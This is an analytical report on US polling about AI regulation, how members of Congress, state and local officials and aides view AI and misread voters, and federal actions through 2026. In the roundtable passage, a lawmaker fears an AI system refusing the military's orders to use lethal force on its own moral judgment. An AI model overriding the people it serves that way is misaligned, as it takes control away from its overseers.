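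TechNet's pollster then told respondents that state legislatures had considered more than 1,000 AI bills that year and asked how worried they were that this "fragmented system" would make it harder to beat China. Statements about small companies, security and foreign rivals followed. In one question, respondents heard two sentences on how conflicting state laws would hurt startups and one on how slow federal regulation is, before saying how concerned they were about the startups. All these arguments did far less for TechNet's position than the wording of the original choice had. When the pollster repeated that choice at the end, support for a single policy had risen by only 4 points, to 75%. In TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), conducted that June with much the same questions, it rose from 71% to 76%.

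Groups that favor state laws got very different results. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reports a YouGov poll published in the same month as TechNet's. In that poll, 57% opposed efforts in Congress to block state AI regulation through a military spending bill, and 19% supported them. Some of the 57% may have objected mainly to using a military bill. In December, Morning Consult, TechNet's own pollster, surveyed 1,800 voters for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a critic of the large technology companies. By two to one, they said states should be able to pass their own AI rules and opposed preemption.

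These groups also use loaded questions. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 70% of voters thought Congress should not stop states from regulating AI because doing so could roll back protections for children. Because the statement included that reason, it is hard to tell how many people would have opposed preemption without it. In an earlier poll, the Institute for Family Studies made voters choose between laws to make chatbots safer for children and laws to "advance and subsidize the AI industry", and few people would choose the second over protecting children.

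These results are compatible because many voters want states to regulate AI until Congress passes a federal law. When the AI Policy Institute offered that option in June 2026, half of voters chose it, while 20% wanted states to set their own rules and 16% wanted to bar them from regulating AI at all. A voter in the first group could consistently tell TechNet that she wants one national policy and tell the Tech Oversight Project that states should be free to act. TechNet's polls show that most people want a national standard, but they do not show that people would give up state laws before they get one.

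TechNet's questions concern who should make the rules. It did not ask voters in either of its two surveys whether they wanted more or less regulation, so its results do not contradict the cautious majorities in other polls. Those majorities were not limited to polls by safety advocates. Gallup's survey partner wants the United States to win the AI competition, and America's New Majority Project set out to learn whether fear of China weakens support for limits. The project found that this fear does weaken support, but that limits were still more popular than speed.

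The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for oversight, says it paired most options with their "strongest objection", but the wording of its best-known question does not fit that description. Voters chose mandatory guardrails over no regulation by 78% to 8%. The guardrails would prevent people from using AI to create bioweapons, while the other option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. The question did not mention any cost of guardrails, though an opponent of regulation would have raised slower progress, higher prices or the advantage to China.

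In three other forced choices, the institute gave a reason for each option. Voters preferred a government focus on safety review over helping American companies develop AI quickly (69% to 19%), a review like the one for new drugs over light-touch oversight (68% to 20%), and standards led by the government over standards led by companies (62% to 24%). These results are more useful than the 78%, and they are 9 to 16 points lower.

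### Testing, pauses and agreements with other countries

Support for testing AI systems before release holds up well. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% of adults wanted an independent review of the most powerful systems before companies deploy them. When the AI Policy Institute told voters that opponents thought mandatory tests would slow innovation and give the government too much control, 71% still supported a bill to require them and 13% opposed it. That support is 18 points below Verasight's figure but still a large majority, with 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans in favor.

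Public support for testing AI systems depends on who does it. In Gallup's survey, where people could choose more than one tester, 72% wanted independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the company itself. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support fell to 59% when the question specified testing by government experts and mentioned critics' warnings of too much government influence over private companies. That fits the low confidence in federal regulation that other pollsters have found. An official who wants to keep public support for testing would do better to promise independent laboratories than a new government bureau.

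People also support testing after learning more about it. *Large bipartisan majorities favor government regulation of AI*, by Kull, Lewitus and Thomas, describes a February 2024 survey of 3,610 registered voters. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gave them briefings and arguments for and against each proposal, which experts on both sides had checked. Afterward, 81% wanted AI programs that make important decisions, for example in hiring or banking, to pass a test before anyone uses them. 77% wanted government audits of programs already in use, and 74% wanted a new federal agency.

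Majorities in that survey also found many of the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that regulation would stifle innovation. They may have accepted the drawbacks and wanted the rules anyway, or some of them may have called every argument convincing, which would be acquiescence again. The survey is more than two years old, and the tests and audits it covered were for programs that make decisions about people, not for frontier AI. It shows that support for regulation can survive a briefing, but not how voters would judge the systems of 2026.

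Most Republican voters would support more than testing if the danger were clear. ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), a survey of Republican voters for an advocacy group, found that 81% would let the federal government delay the release of an AI system if national security experts had determined that it posed a serious cyber or biological threat. That power would apply only after experts had found a threat, whereas a precautionary policy would allow a delay while the danger was still in doubt.

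A general pause has weaker support. In March 2023, an open letter from technology leaders and researchers called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. YouGov tried three wordings of a question about it and found 58% to 61% in support and 19% to 23% opposed. Rethink Priorities then asked a more neutral version, which attributed the letter to "some" technology leaders instead of over 1,000 and mentioned that others disagreed. In response, 51% supported the pause, 25% opposed it and 20% were neutral.

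One of YouGov's wordings also included an opposing view and still got 60% support, so the mention of disagreement probably wasn't what lowered support in the Rethink Priorities poll. The difference is smaller among people who took a side, with 67% support in the Rethink Priorities poll (51 divided by 76) and 74% in that YouGov version (60 divided by 81). The wording therefore changed the size of the majority, but most people who had a view favored a pause in both polls.

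Offering people a milder alternative makes a much larger difference. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, one option was a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than existing ones until research proves they would be safe. Voters preferred this to no regulation by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory guardrails, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the guardrails. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of all voters chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. Similarly, 57% supported a local ban on data centers when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, but 38% did when the alternative was data centers whose AI systems would be subject to guardrails.

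This also casts doubt on the most dramatic figure showing support for a halt. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Taken literally, that is a conditional ban, yet about a fifth chose a ban when guardrails were available. "Smarter than humans" is a higher bar than "more powerful than today", and some voters may see guardrails as a way to demonstrate control. But an official who read the 82% as a demand to stop frontier development would misread most of these voters, who seem to want AI companies to proceed under binding rules. They were not asked to consider whether the guardrails would work.

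Support for working with other countries varies most with the wording. In the May 2026 Fox poll, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. In the same month, 77% of Republican voters in ARI's poll supported having President Trump negotiate an AI agreement with China. The mention of Trump probably reassured many of them, and they did not have to choose between an agreement and independence.

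Mentioning allies also increases support for cooperation. When Gallup asked how the United States should develop its AI technology, 42% preferred working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of close allies, and 14% alone. After hearing that an agreement could hold America back while China continued without restrictions, 55% of voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute supported shared safety standards and 26% opposed them. Republicans supported them by 49% to 33%. In the 2024 Maryland survey, 77% of respondents and 71% of Republicans favored an international agency to inspect large AI projects.

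Much of the difference may depend on whether people imagine an agreement with Britain or with China. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, 74% of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement to limit AI. Such an agreement would therefore be easier to defend to voters if it included a way to check that China was complying.

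## What do US officials think about AI, and what do they think voters want?

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI dozens of times since 2023, but nobody appears to have asked members of Congress and voters the same questions and published both sets of answers. The evidence on officials consists of a journalist's interpretation of members' public statements, a few surveys of state and local officials, and some polls of congressional aides. Most of these don't use the same questions as the public polls, so subtracting one percentage from the other would not reliably measure the gap between officials and the public.

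### How NOTUS sorted Congress

The broadest evidence on Congress comes from a database that Anusha Mathur, an editor at the news outlet NOTUS, described in June 2026. She collected members' public statements on AI and the bills they had proposed, and classified them as "critical", "positive" or "mixed". She usually counted members as critical if they had sponsored a bill for more safeguards or made skeptical remarks, and as positive if they had called for deregulation to advance AI. She found enough material on 256 of the 535 members, although her party totals (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255.

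Nearly 70% of the Republicans in the database were generally positive and fewer than 15% were critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60% were generally critical and fewer than 15% were positive. Across the two parties, at most about 98 members were critical and 103 were positive, with at least 50 in between. Because the parties lean in opposite directions, the members as a group do not lean clearly toward either side.

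Voters divide much less by party than members do. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, majorities in both parties said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Together with Mathur's figures, this suggests that Republican members are further from their voters than Democratic members are from theirs. But a member can be positive about AI and still want more rules for it. None of the Republicans Mathur spoke to opposed all regulation, so some members in her positive group might have answered Annenberg's question the same way most of their voters did.

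Her categories also combine several subjects. Senator Mike Lee's call for faster permits for AI infrastructure counted as positive, and Senator Ron Wyden's warning about government intrusion on privacy counted as critical. A senator could agree with both men and also want every frontier model tested before release, so neither remark shows whether a member holds the precautionary position.

Mathur calls her method "inherently subjective". She emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their label. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements, and she adjusted the labels in response.

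Most of the complaints came from Democrats whom Mathur had labeled critical. Their communications staff told her that the label oversimplified their bosses' views. Representative Dave Min of California had said he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects. After hearing how she had classified him, he sent a statement that began with the "tremendous innovation" AI was bringing, and she moved him to "mixed". The only Republican office that asked for a change wanted its member classified as very positive.

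The first version of the database counted 12 more Democrats as critical. Those 12 make up 9% of the 134 Democrats, so before the complaints nearly 70% would have been in the critical group, about the same as the share of Republicans who were positive.

Some of these offices were probably correcting an error, since few members oppose AI outright. Others may have worried about moderate voters or about donors, whom Mathur also mentions. A member can believe that voters want AI regulated and still expect them to dislike a politician who seems hostile to technology, so this doesn't necessarily mean Democrats don't realize how cautious voters are.

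### Local and state officials

Surveys reflect officials' private views more closely than speeches do, though the largest surveys are now dated. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023, after it. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

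Chance would rarely produce a change of more than 6 points between two random samples of this size, so the 18-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The officials also became more pessimistic about AI's overall effect up to the year 2100. In 2022, 37% expected it to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, 22% expected it to be positive and 55% negative.

Democrats and Republicans in these surveys expected similar effects from AI and disagreed more about policy. Over the two waves, 83% of the officials expected more surveillance, and 48% expected fewer jobs in their community, while 17% expected more. Most (72%) thought that rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair would benefit the country, though Democrats favored them more than Republicans did.

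In 2023, local officials seem to have been about as cautious as the public. Of those surveyed, 74% supported regulating AI, close to the 70% of Americans who, by Rethink Priorities' estimate that spring, wanted a federal agency for AI. But the two questions differed, and the officials were asked whether they agreed that AI should be regulated, which may have raised their figure because people tend to agree with survey statements. Most of the officials (57%) also thought it unlikely that they would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so like ordinary poll respondents, they could support regulation without expecting to vote on it.

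*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) allows a closer comparison with the public because it surveyed state legislators using many questions from an earlier study of public and expert opinion. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices, or about 2%. The sample resembled the full population in sex and length of service but had too few Democrats. Legislators who answer an email about AI policy may also care more about it than their colleagues, and all answered before ChatGPT was released.

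Of those who replied, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose between two views, 73%, including 70% of Republicans, said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators needed to take more seriously. The other option was that AI's benefits for innovation were tremendous and its risks would not be too hard to address.

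The parties disagreed about how to act on that concern. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Among Republicans, 53% preferred less formal oversight and 8% industry self-regulation. Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part, so the 29-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points. The difference is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger.

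Jacobson and her colleagues saw the same thing in the Illinois legislature. In 2019, members of both parties voted for a law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review their video interviews. Two years later, the legislature considered an amendment requiring employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied solely on AI to select people for in-person interviews. A small group of Republicans opposed it, even though it had no means of enforcement. A legislator may sincerely tell a researcher that AI's risks are a major concern and still vote against a particular way of dealing with them.

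Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports on a more recent, anonymous poll of the Ohio General Assembly, which 40 members answered in March 2026. Among Democrats, 73% wanted the federal government to regulate AI, 7% wanted the state to do it and 20% were undecided. Among Republicans, 28% chose federal regulation, 40% chose state regulation, 24% were undecided and 8% wanted no regulation. These percentages fit 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 8% would be two people.

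The Ohio legislators generally viewed AI favorably. Only 10% said they saw it mainly in terms of job displacement, and 3% (presumably one person) thought people should avoid it. Yet about two-thirds of the Republicans named a level of government that should regulate it. Forty replies from one state cannot represent legislators nationally, but they show that an official who views AI favorably may still want it regulated.

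### What congressional aides say

Unelected congressional aides draft bills and advise the members who vote on them. In Capitol Pulse, a survey of aides described in HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, 57% favored a combination of federal and state regulation of AI, and 37% wanted only federal regulation. The results were almost the same for Republican and Democratic aides, although President Trump was pushing to preempt state regulation. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* publicized the finding in February 2026.

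Capitol Pulse also asked whether government or private industry should regulate AI. HillFaith reports that 96% of Democratic aides and 77% of Republican aides chose government. If Republican aides think like their bosses, this fits with what Mathur heard from Republican members, who wanted some rules, but few.

These figures are weak evidence, because HillFaith doesn't say how many aides it surveyed or when. It averaged the two parties' results to get an overall figure of 86% for government regulation, which is correct only if equal numbers of aides from each party replied. It also reports 88% for aides over 30 and 94% for younger aides. Both are above 86%, so the overall figure must be too low unless many aides did not give their age.

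Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) discloses more about its sample, which was 85 senior aides split almost evenly between the parties. A quarter of them thought Congress was likely to preempt state AI rules in 2026, and 70% thought it was unlikely. Republican aides were more likely than Democratic aides to expect it (38% to 11%). These are predictions about Congress, and they don't show what the aides prefer, because an aide who expects a bill to fail may still want it to pass.

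Punchbowl News says in *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation* that most lawmakers want Congress to take the lead, citing another of its surveys of senior aides. Aides know their bosses well, but a member's own answer could differ, especially on a subject where members are trying to avoid being labeled.

### Officials and residents in local meetings

Researchers can use transcripts of local government meetings to compare what officials and residents say about data centers. Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, searched nearly 150,000 transcripts and found 1,707 that discussed data centers. They divided these discussions into about 10,000 short passages and used a language model to label each passage's main speaker and tone.

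When only officials spoke about data centers, positive passages outnumbered negative ones by nearly 25 percentage points. In meetings where members of the public accounted for more than three-quarters of the discussion, negative passages led by about 60 points. The language model that labeled the speakers sometimes confused them, agreeing with the researchers' own labels 74% of the time for officials and 81% for the public. If those errors were random, they would have made the two groups look more alike, so the true difference may be larger.

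A more serious problem is that residents who dislike a project have more reason to attend a council meeting than residents who don't mind it. The meetings with many public speakers may also have been about the least popular projects, which would make officials seem more favorable than they would if they and the public were compared on the same proposals. Still, opposition is not limited to people who attend meetings. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* surveyed more than 3,200 adults and found that 65% opposed a data center in their local area, while fewer than one in five supported one.

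The study is good evidence that local officials and residents disagree about data centers, but it provides little evidence about their views on AI risk. Residents objected to noise, air pollution and water use, and speakers were most positive about economic development. An official who expects new tax revenue and a resident who lives beside the site could disagree just as sharply about a warehouse. The "officials" in the study included appointed staff as well as elected ones.

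### The reasons officials give

Permissive officials often talk about the long run. Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky told NOTUS that AI was a matter of economic competitiveness, national security and China. The argument from rivalry with China has three steps:

1. The country with the most capable AI will gain a lasting military and economic advantage.
2. Regulation would slow American companies without slowing Chinese ones.
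3. So regulation today could leave the United States worse off for a long time.

Like Speaker Johnson's objection to a moratorium, this argument is based on long-term consequences, but critics can challenge it on other grounds. The effect on the race depends on the rule, since a two-week test would delay American companies much less than a ban. An agreement that China also kept would remove the disadvantage. If the most capable systems cannot be controlled, the country that builds them first may gain nothing from its lead.

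Other Republicans stress growth and limited government. Representative Vince Fong of California said that regulating now would stifle innovation and deprive Americans of AI's benefits. Representative Tom McClintock, also of California, expected a "quantum leap" in humanity's quality of life and wrote that "the less government is involved in this, the better". Someone can hold that view while thinking long term, because a person who believes that regulators usually make mistakes and that bad rules are hard to repeal will oppose rules meant to prevent distant harms as well as immediate ones.

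Republicans disagree about how much to regulate AI. During the dispute over a moratorium on state AI laws, IAPP's *A view from DC* described a clash between Republicans who defended states' rights or distrusted large technology companies and those who wanted as little regulation as possible. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is among the party's best-known AI skeptics. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), he is betting that children's safety, fears about jobs and rising costs can turn Republicans against the technology companies.

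Many of the reasons cautious officials give are more immediate than rivalry with China. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, complained about the cost of data centers and chatbots that say dangerous things to children. Representative Chellie Pingree, a Maine Democrat, said that people who lost their jobs would ask what she was doing for them. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Min's office, describes a House roundtable in April 2026 at which members of both parties raised a wide range of worries. Democrat James Walkinshaw was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive data to chatbots. Republican John McGuire feared that an AI system might stop the US military from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral.

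Caution among officials, as among voters, therefore doesn't prove that they are thinking about the long term. Officials' public reasons may also differ from their real ones. An official who feared an industry-funded campaign against him would be unlikely to tell a reporter. One check is whether an official also opposes rules unrelated to his stated reason. If he cites China when he opposes testing of frontier models but also opposes limits on chatbots for children, which would hardly affect competition with China, then China is probably not his only reason.

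### Do officials misread their voters?

An official may resist what voters want because she disagrees with them or because she misjudges what they want. Political scientists can separate the two by asking officials to estimate how many of their constituents support a policy and comparing the estimates with actual support. If 70% of a district wants mandatory AI testing and its representative guesses 45%, she has underestimated support by 25 percentage points, regardless of her own view on testing.

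In *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) asked 3,765 state-level politicians in 2012 and 2014 what their constituents thought about nine issues. Politicians from both parties greatly overestimated how many of their constituents supported conservative policies, and Republicans accounted for much of the error. The pattern was the same across states, districts and methods of measurement.

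Congressional aides make similar mistakes. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed senior aides in 2016 for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*. According to Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion*, they asked chiefs of staff and legislative directors in 91 congressional offices to estimate local support for five proposals, including repeal of the Affordable Care Act. The estimates were often far off.

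*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* found that aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had more distorted perceptions of their constituents' opinions. Aides who already believe their constituents are conservative may be more inclined to consult such groups, so the link doesn't necessarily mean that lobbyists misled anyone. The paper also found that aides' own opinions influenced their estimates.

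Officials in other countries make the same kind of error. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues (2023) interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found that most overestimated how right-wing citizens were. These countries have very different political systems, so American campaign finance and the two-party system cannot fully explain the error.

In the Niskanen Center interview *Elites misperceive the public*, one of the researchers behind a later study of unelected elites described a large "false consensus effect", meaning that they tended to assume the public shared their opinions. The interviewer noted that the study gave less support to the idea of a general conservative bias.

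Warning officials about this habit doesn't seem to be enough. The article *Understanding and reducing biases in elite beliefs about the electorate* examines two possible causes of officials' errors, their personal biases and their unequal exposure to different voters. Encouraging officials not to project their own views onto the public made them overestimate support for their favored policies less, but it did not make them better at identifying what the majority wanted. They would presumably need better information about voters to do that.

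These findings lead to different predictions about AI. If officials have a general conservative bias, members of both parties should underestimate support for AI regulation. If they mainly project their own opinions, permissive Republicans should underestimate it, but Democrats who are critical of AI might estimate it correctly or overestimate it. Asking Democratic members what share of their constituents want stricter rules would help distinguish the two explanations.

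No published study seems to have asked US officials to estimate what voters think about AI, though researchers have asked local and state officials for their own views and pollsters have asked voters for theirs. The University of Virginia project, for example, surveyed only the public. Any claim that officials misread voters on AI is therefore an inference from other issues.

The inference is plausible partly because of where officials get their information. According to *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of how governments consult the public on AI, officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it. When Jacobson and colleagues asked state legislators whom it was most important to listen to on AI policy, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. If relying on business groups distorts officials' perceptions of public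 opinion on AI, as it may on other subjects, Republicans should misjudge that opinion more than Democrats do.

But some permissive officials clearly know that they have a problem with public opinion. The Washington Times (2026) reported on an April discussion among Republican senators about data centers and the AI race, in which Bernie Moreno of Ohio argued that AI's supporters had to "go on offense on communication" and tell positive stories about wages and work-life balance. He would have had little reason to argue this if he thought the public was already on his side. Local officials who have sat through hours of complaints about a data center almost certainly know about the opposition too.

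A poll of one district shows how hard it is to tell whether an official disagrees with voters or doesn't know what they think. In June 2026, the Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reported that most voters in the Massachusetts district of Lori Trahan, a Democrat, opposed her efforts to "weaken" laws on chatbots and catastrophic AI risk. "Weaken" is the group's word, and the group opposes her policy. Because nobody asked Trahan to guess the result in advance, even the same result from a neutral question wouldn't show whether she had misjudged her constituents' views or knew them and believed her approach would serve them better.

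Verasight found that confirmed voters, especially primary voters, were more skeptical of AI and more supportive of oversight than nonvoters. An official's case therefore also seems weak if it defends a low estimate by saying that the people who answer polls are not the people who vote.

A test would have to ask officials both how many voters support an AI policy and how much those voters care about it. Suppose a House member estimates that 70% of her constituents want frontier models tested before release, but that only 2% would change their vote over it. If both estimates are correct, she understands her voters and may still decide she can safely ignore them on this issue.

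## What has the US government done, and which officials are out of step?

Between January 2025 and early December 2026, Congress passed no general law on AI safety. President Trump repeatedly tried to stop the states from making their own AI laws, but several made them anyway. How far American officials are from the public therefore depends on which officials are being compared.

### The White House

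On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he argued that American companies need freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win a race with foreign adversaries, and that 50 different sets of state rules get in the way.

A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump relied on lawsuits, money and federal agencies. He told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold part of the federal broadband money from states that had them. He also told the heads of the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to look into ways federal rules could override state ones.

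A year later, these efforts had produced no federal statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's AI act where they conflict. EPIC, a privacy and civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such power.

Half of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll said states should regulate AI until Congress passes a federal law. The order conflicts with that view because Trump wanted to act against state laws before there was a federal law to replace them. He exempted laws on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI, but only from the preemption he planned to request from Congress, so the task force could still sue over them.

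The White House made the request to Congress on March 20, 2026, in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the document as a non-binding list of recommendations. Some would probably please cautious voters. AI services that minors are likely to use would need features to reduce the risk of self-harm, data centers could not raise households' electricity bills, and states would still decide where data centers may go.

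The recommendations on frontier AI were much less cautious. Under them, states could not regulate AI development, and Congress would not create a new federal body to regulate it. Oversight would be left to existing agencies and industry-led standards.

As TechNet's polls showed, many voters agree with Trump that the country should have one national standard. But the White House wanted this standard to be "minimally burdensome", while most Americans want more regulation of AI.

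The administration became more concerned about frontier AI in the spring. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. He writes that the administration had spent months before then dismissing the national security risks.

On June 2, Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't require a license or clearance, and it doesn't let the government delay a release if officials find something alarming.

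An earlier draft of Trump's AI executive order asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Trump postponed the order for two weeks over concerns that it could stifle innovation. The voluntary framework was still confidential in September, so outsiders could not check how the reviews would work. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it.

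Trump has not asked Congress for the power to delay a dangerous AI model, though most Republican voters supported that power in a May poll by the group ARI.

The accord that he and six technology executives signed on September 29 also leaves the companies in charge. Each company sets up controls on its models, has an internal team check them, brings in an outside auditor, and appoints a committee of its own board to receive the reports, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the accord a formal version of industry self-regulation. But the signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps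 into laws or regulations."

### The ten-year moratorium

Congress had refused twice to block state AI laws before Trump tried to do it by executive order. In May 2025, the House passed his tax and spending bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but restricts it to provisions that affect the budget. The Senate version was therefore narrower. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that it would only have barred states that regulate AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure.

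Many Republicans disliked even this version. Most Republican governors signed a letter against the moratorium, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, and parents whose children had died as a result of online harms asked senators to remove it. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main champion, agreed on a shorter one with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican. That compromise collapsed, according to *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025). Blackburn and Democrat Maria Cantwell then proposed removing the moratorium, and the Senate agreed on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

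Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, present the Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium on AI regulation as officials siding with the public. In their April 2025 poll, 58% of Americans, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, wanted strict government regulation of AI. Most of the public would probably have wanted the moratorium removed, but the margin overstates senators' support for removing it. Cruz himself voted for removal, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium from Bill*, presumably because he knew he had lost.

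The senators voted to preserve the states' freedom to pass safeguards, not to enact any themselves. A senator who believed in states' rights could support that without worrying about AI. Blackburn objected that Congress should not block state laws before passing its own protections, which is close to the view half of voters later expressed to the AI Policy Institute.

Supporters of preemption tried again later in 2025 through the annual defense bill. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they failed after broad objections from both parties. Trump signed his executive order that December.

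### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would have set federal rules for frontier developers in exchange for barring states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), large developers would have had to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft could have preempted three state laws on frontier developers.

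Groups that wanted federal safety rules objected to giving up state laws in exchange. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

On July 23, the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill covers only developers who train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce laws that apply to everyone.

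The bill would also let the commerce secretary order a developer to suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and the secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. This power is stronger than any in Trump's orders, but it falls short of the precautionary position because the secretary could act only after finding that a catastrophe was imminent.

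On November 19, Trahan proposed replacing the bill's ceiling on state rules with a floor. Suppose the federal law requires an outside audit every two years, while one state requires an audit every year and another requires none. Under a ceiling, developers would follow the two-year rule in both states. Under a floor, the first state would keep its yearly audits, and the two-year rule would apply in the second. A floor is harder to apply when a state's law is stricter in some ways and looser in others. If a state requires fewer audits but faster incident reports, someone has to decide whether its law is more protective than the federal one.

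*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not accepted the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. ARI had run advertisements in Massachusetts against Trahan's earlier position, and the Tech Oversight Project had publicized a poll of her district. She may have responded to this pressure, or may have needed Republican votes less once her party won the House.

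### How a minority can block a majority

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Most bills go no further than committee. The chair decides which ones get a hearing and a vote, and party leaders decide which of those reach the House floor. A majority of House members can force a vote by signing a petition, but members of the majority party rarely defy their leaders by doing so. Leaders can also stop work before there is a bill. MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts* reports that Speaker Mike Johnson refused to reconvene a bipartisan task force on AI.

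In the Senate, it takes 60 votes to end debate on most bills, so 41 senators can block a bill by keeping debate open, which is called a filibuster. If a bill passes both chambers, the president can veto it. Congress can override the veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

If 55% of the members of each chamber supported mandatory testing of frontier models, a bill requiring it would fall five votes short in the Senate. With 60% support, it would pass both chambers, but the president could still veto it. If members supported testing at the same rate as voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll (71%), Congress could override the veto, with only four Senate votes to spare.

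These rules make it harder to pass any change to the law, including preemption. An ordinary bill to block state AI laws would need 60 votes in the Senate. The moratorium's supporters avoided this by using reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority, but they still could not keep one.

### What the states have done

State legislators have been far more active than Congress. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* counts 1,346 bills in 48 states for part of 2026. The number of bills is a poor measure of caution because the bills cover everything from robocalls to self-driving cars, and some promote AI.

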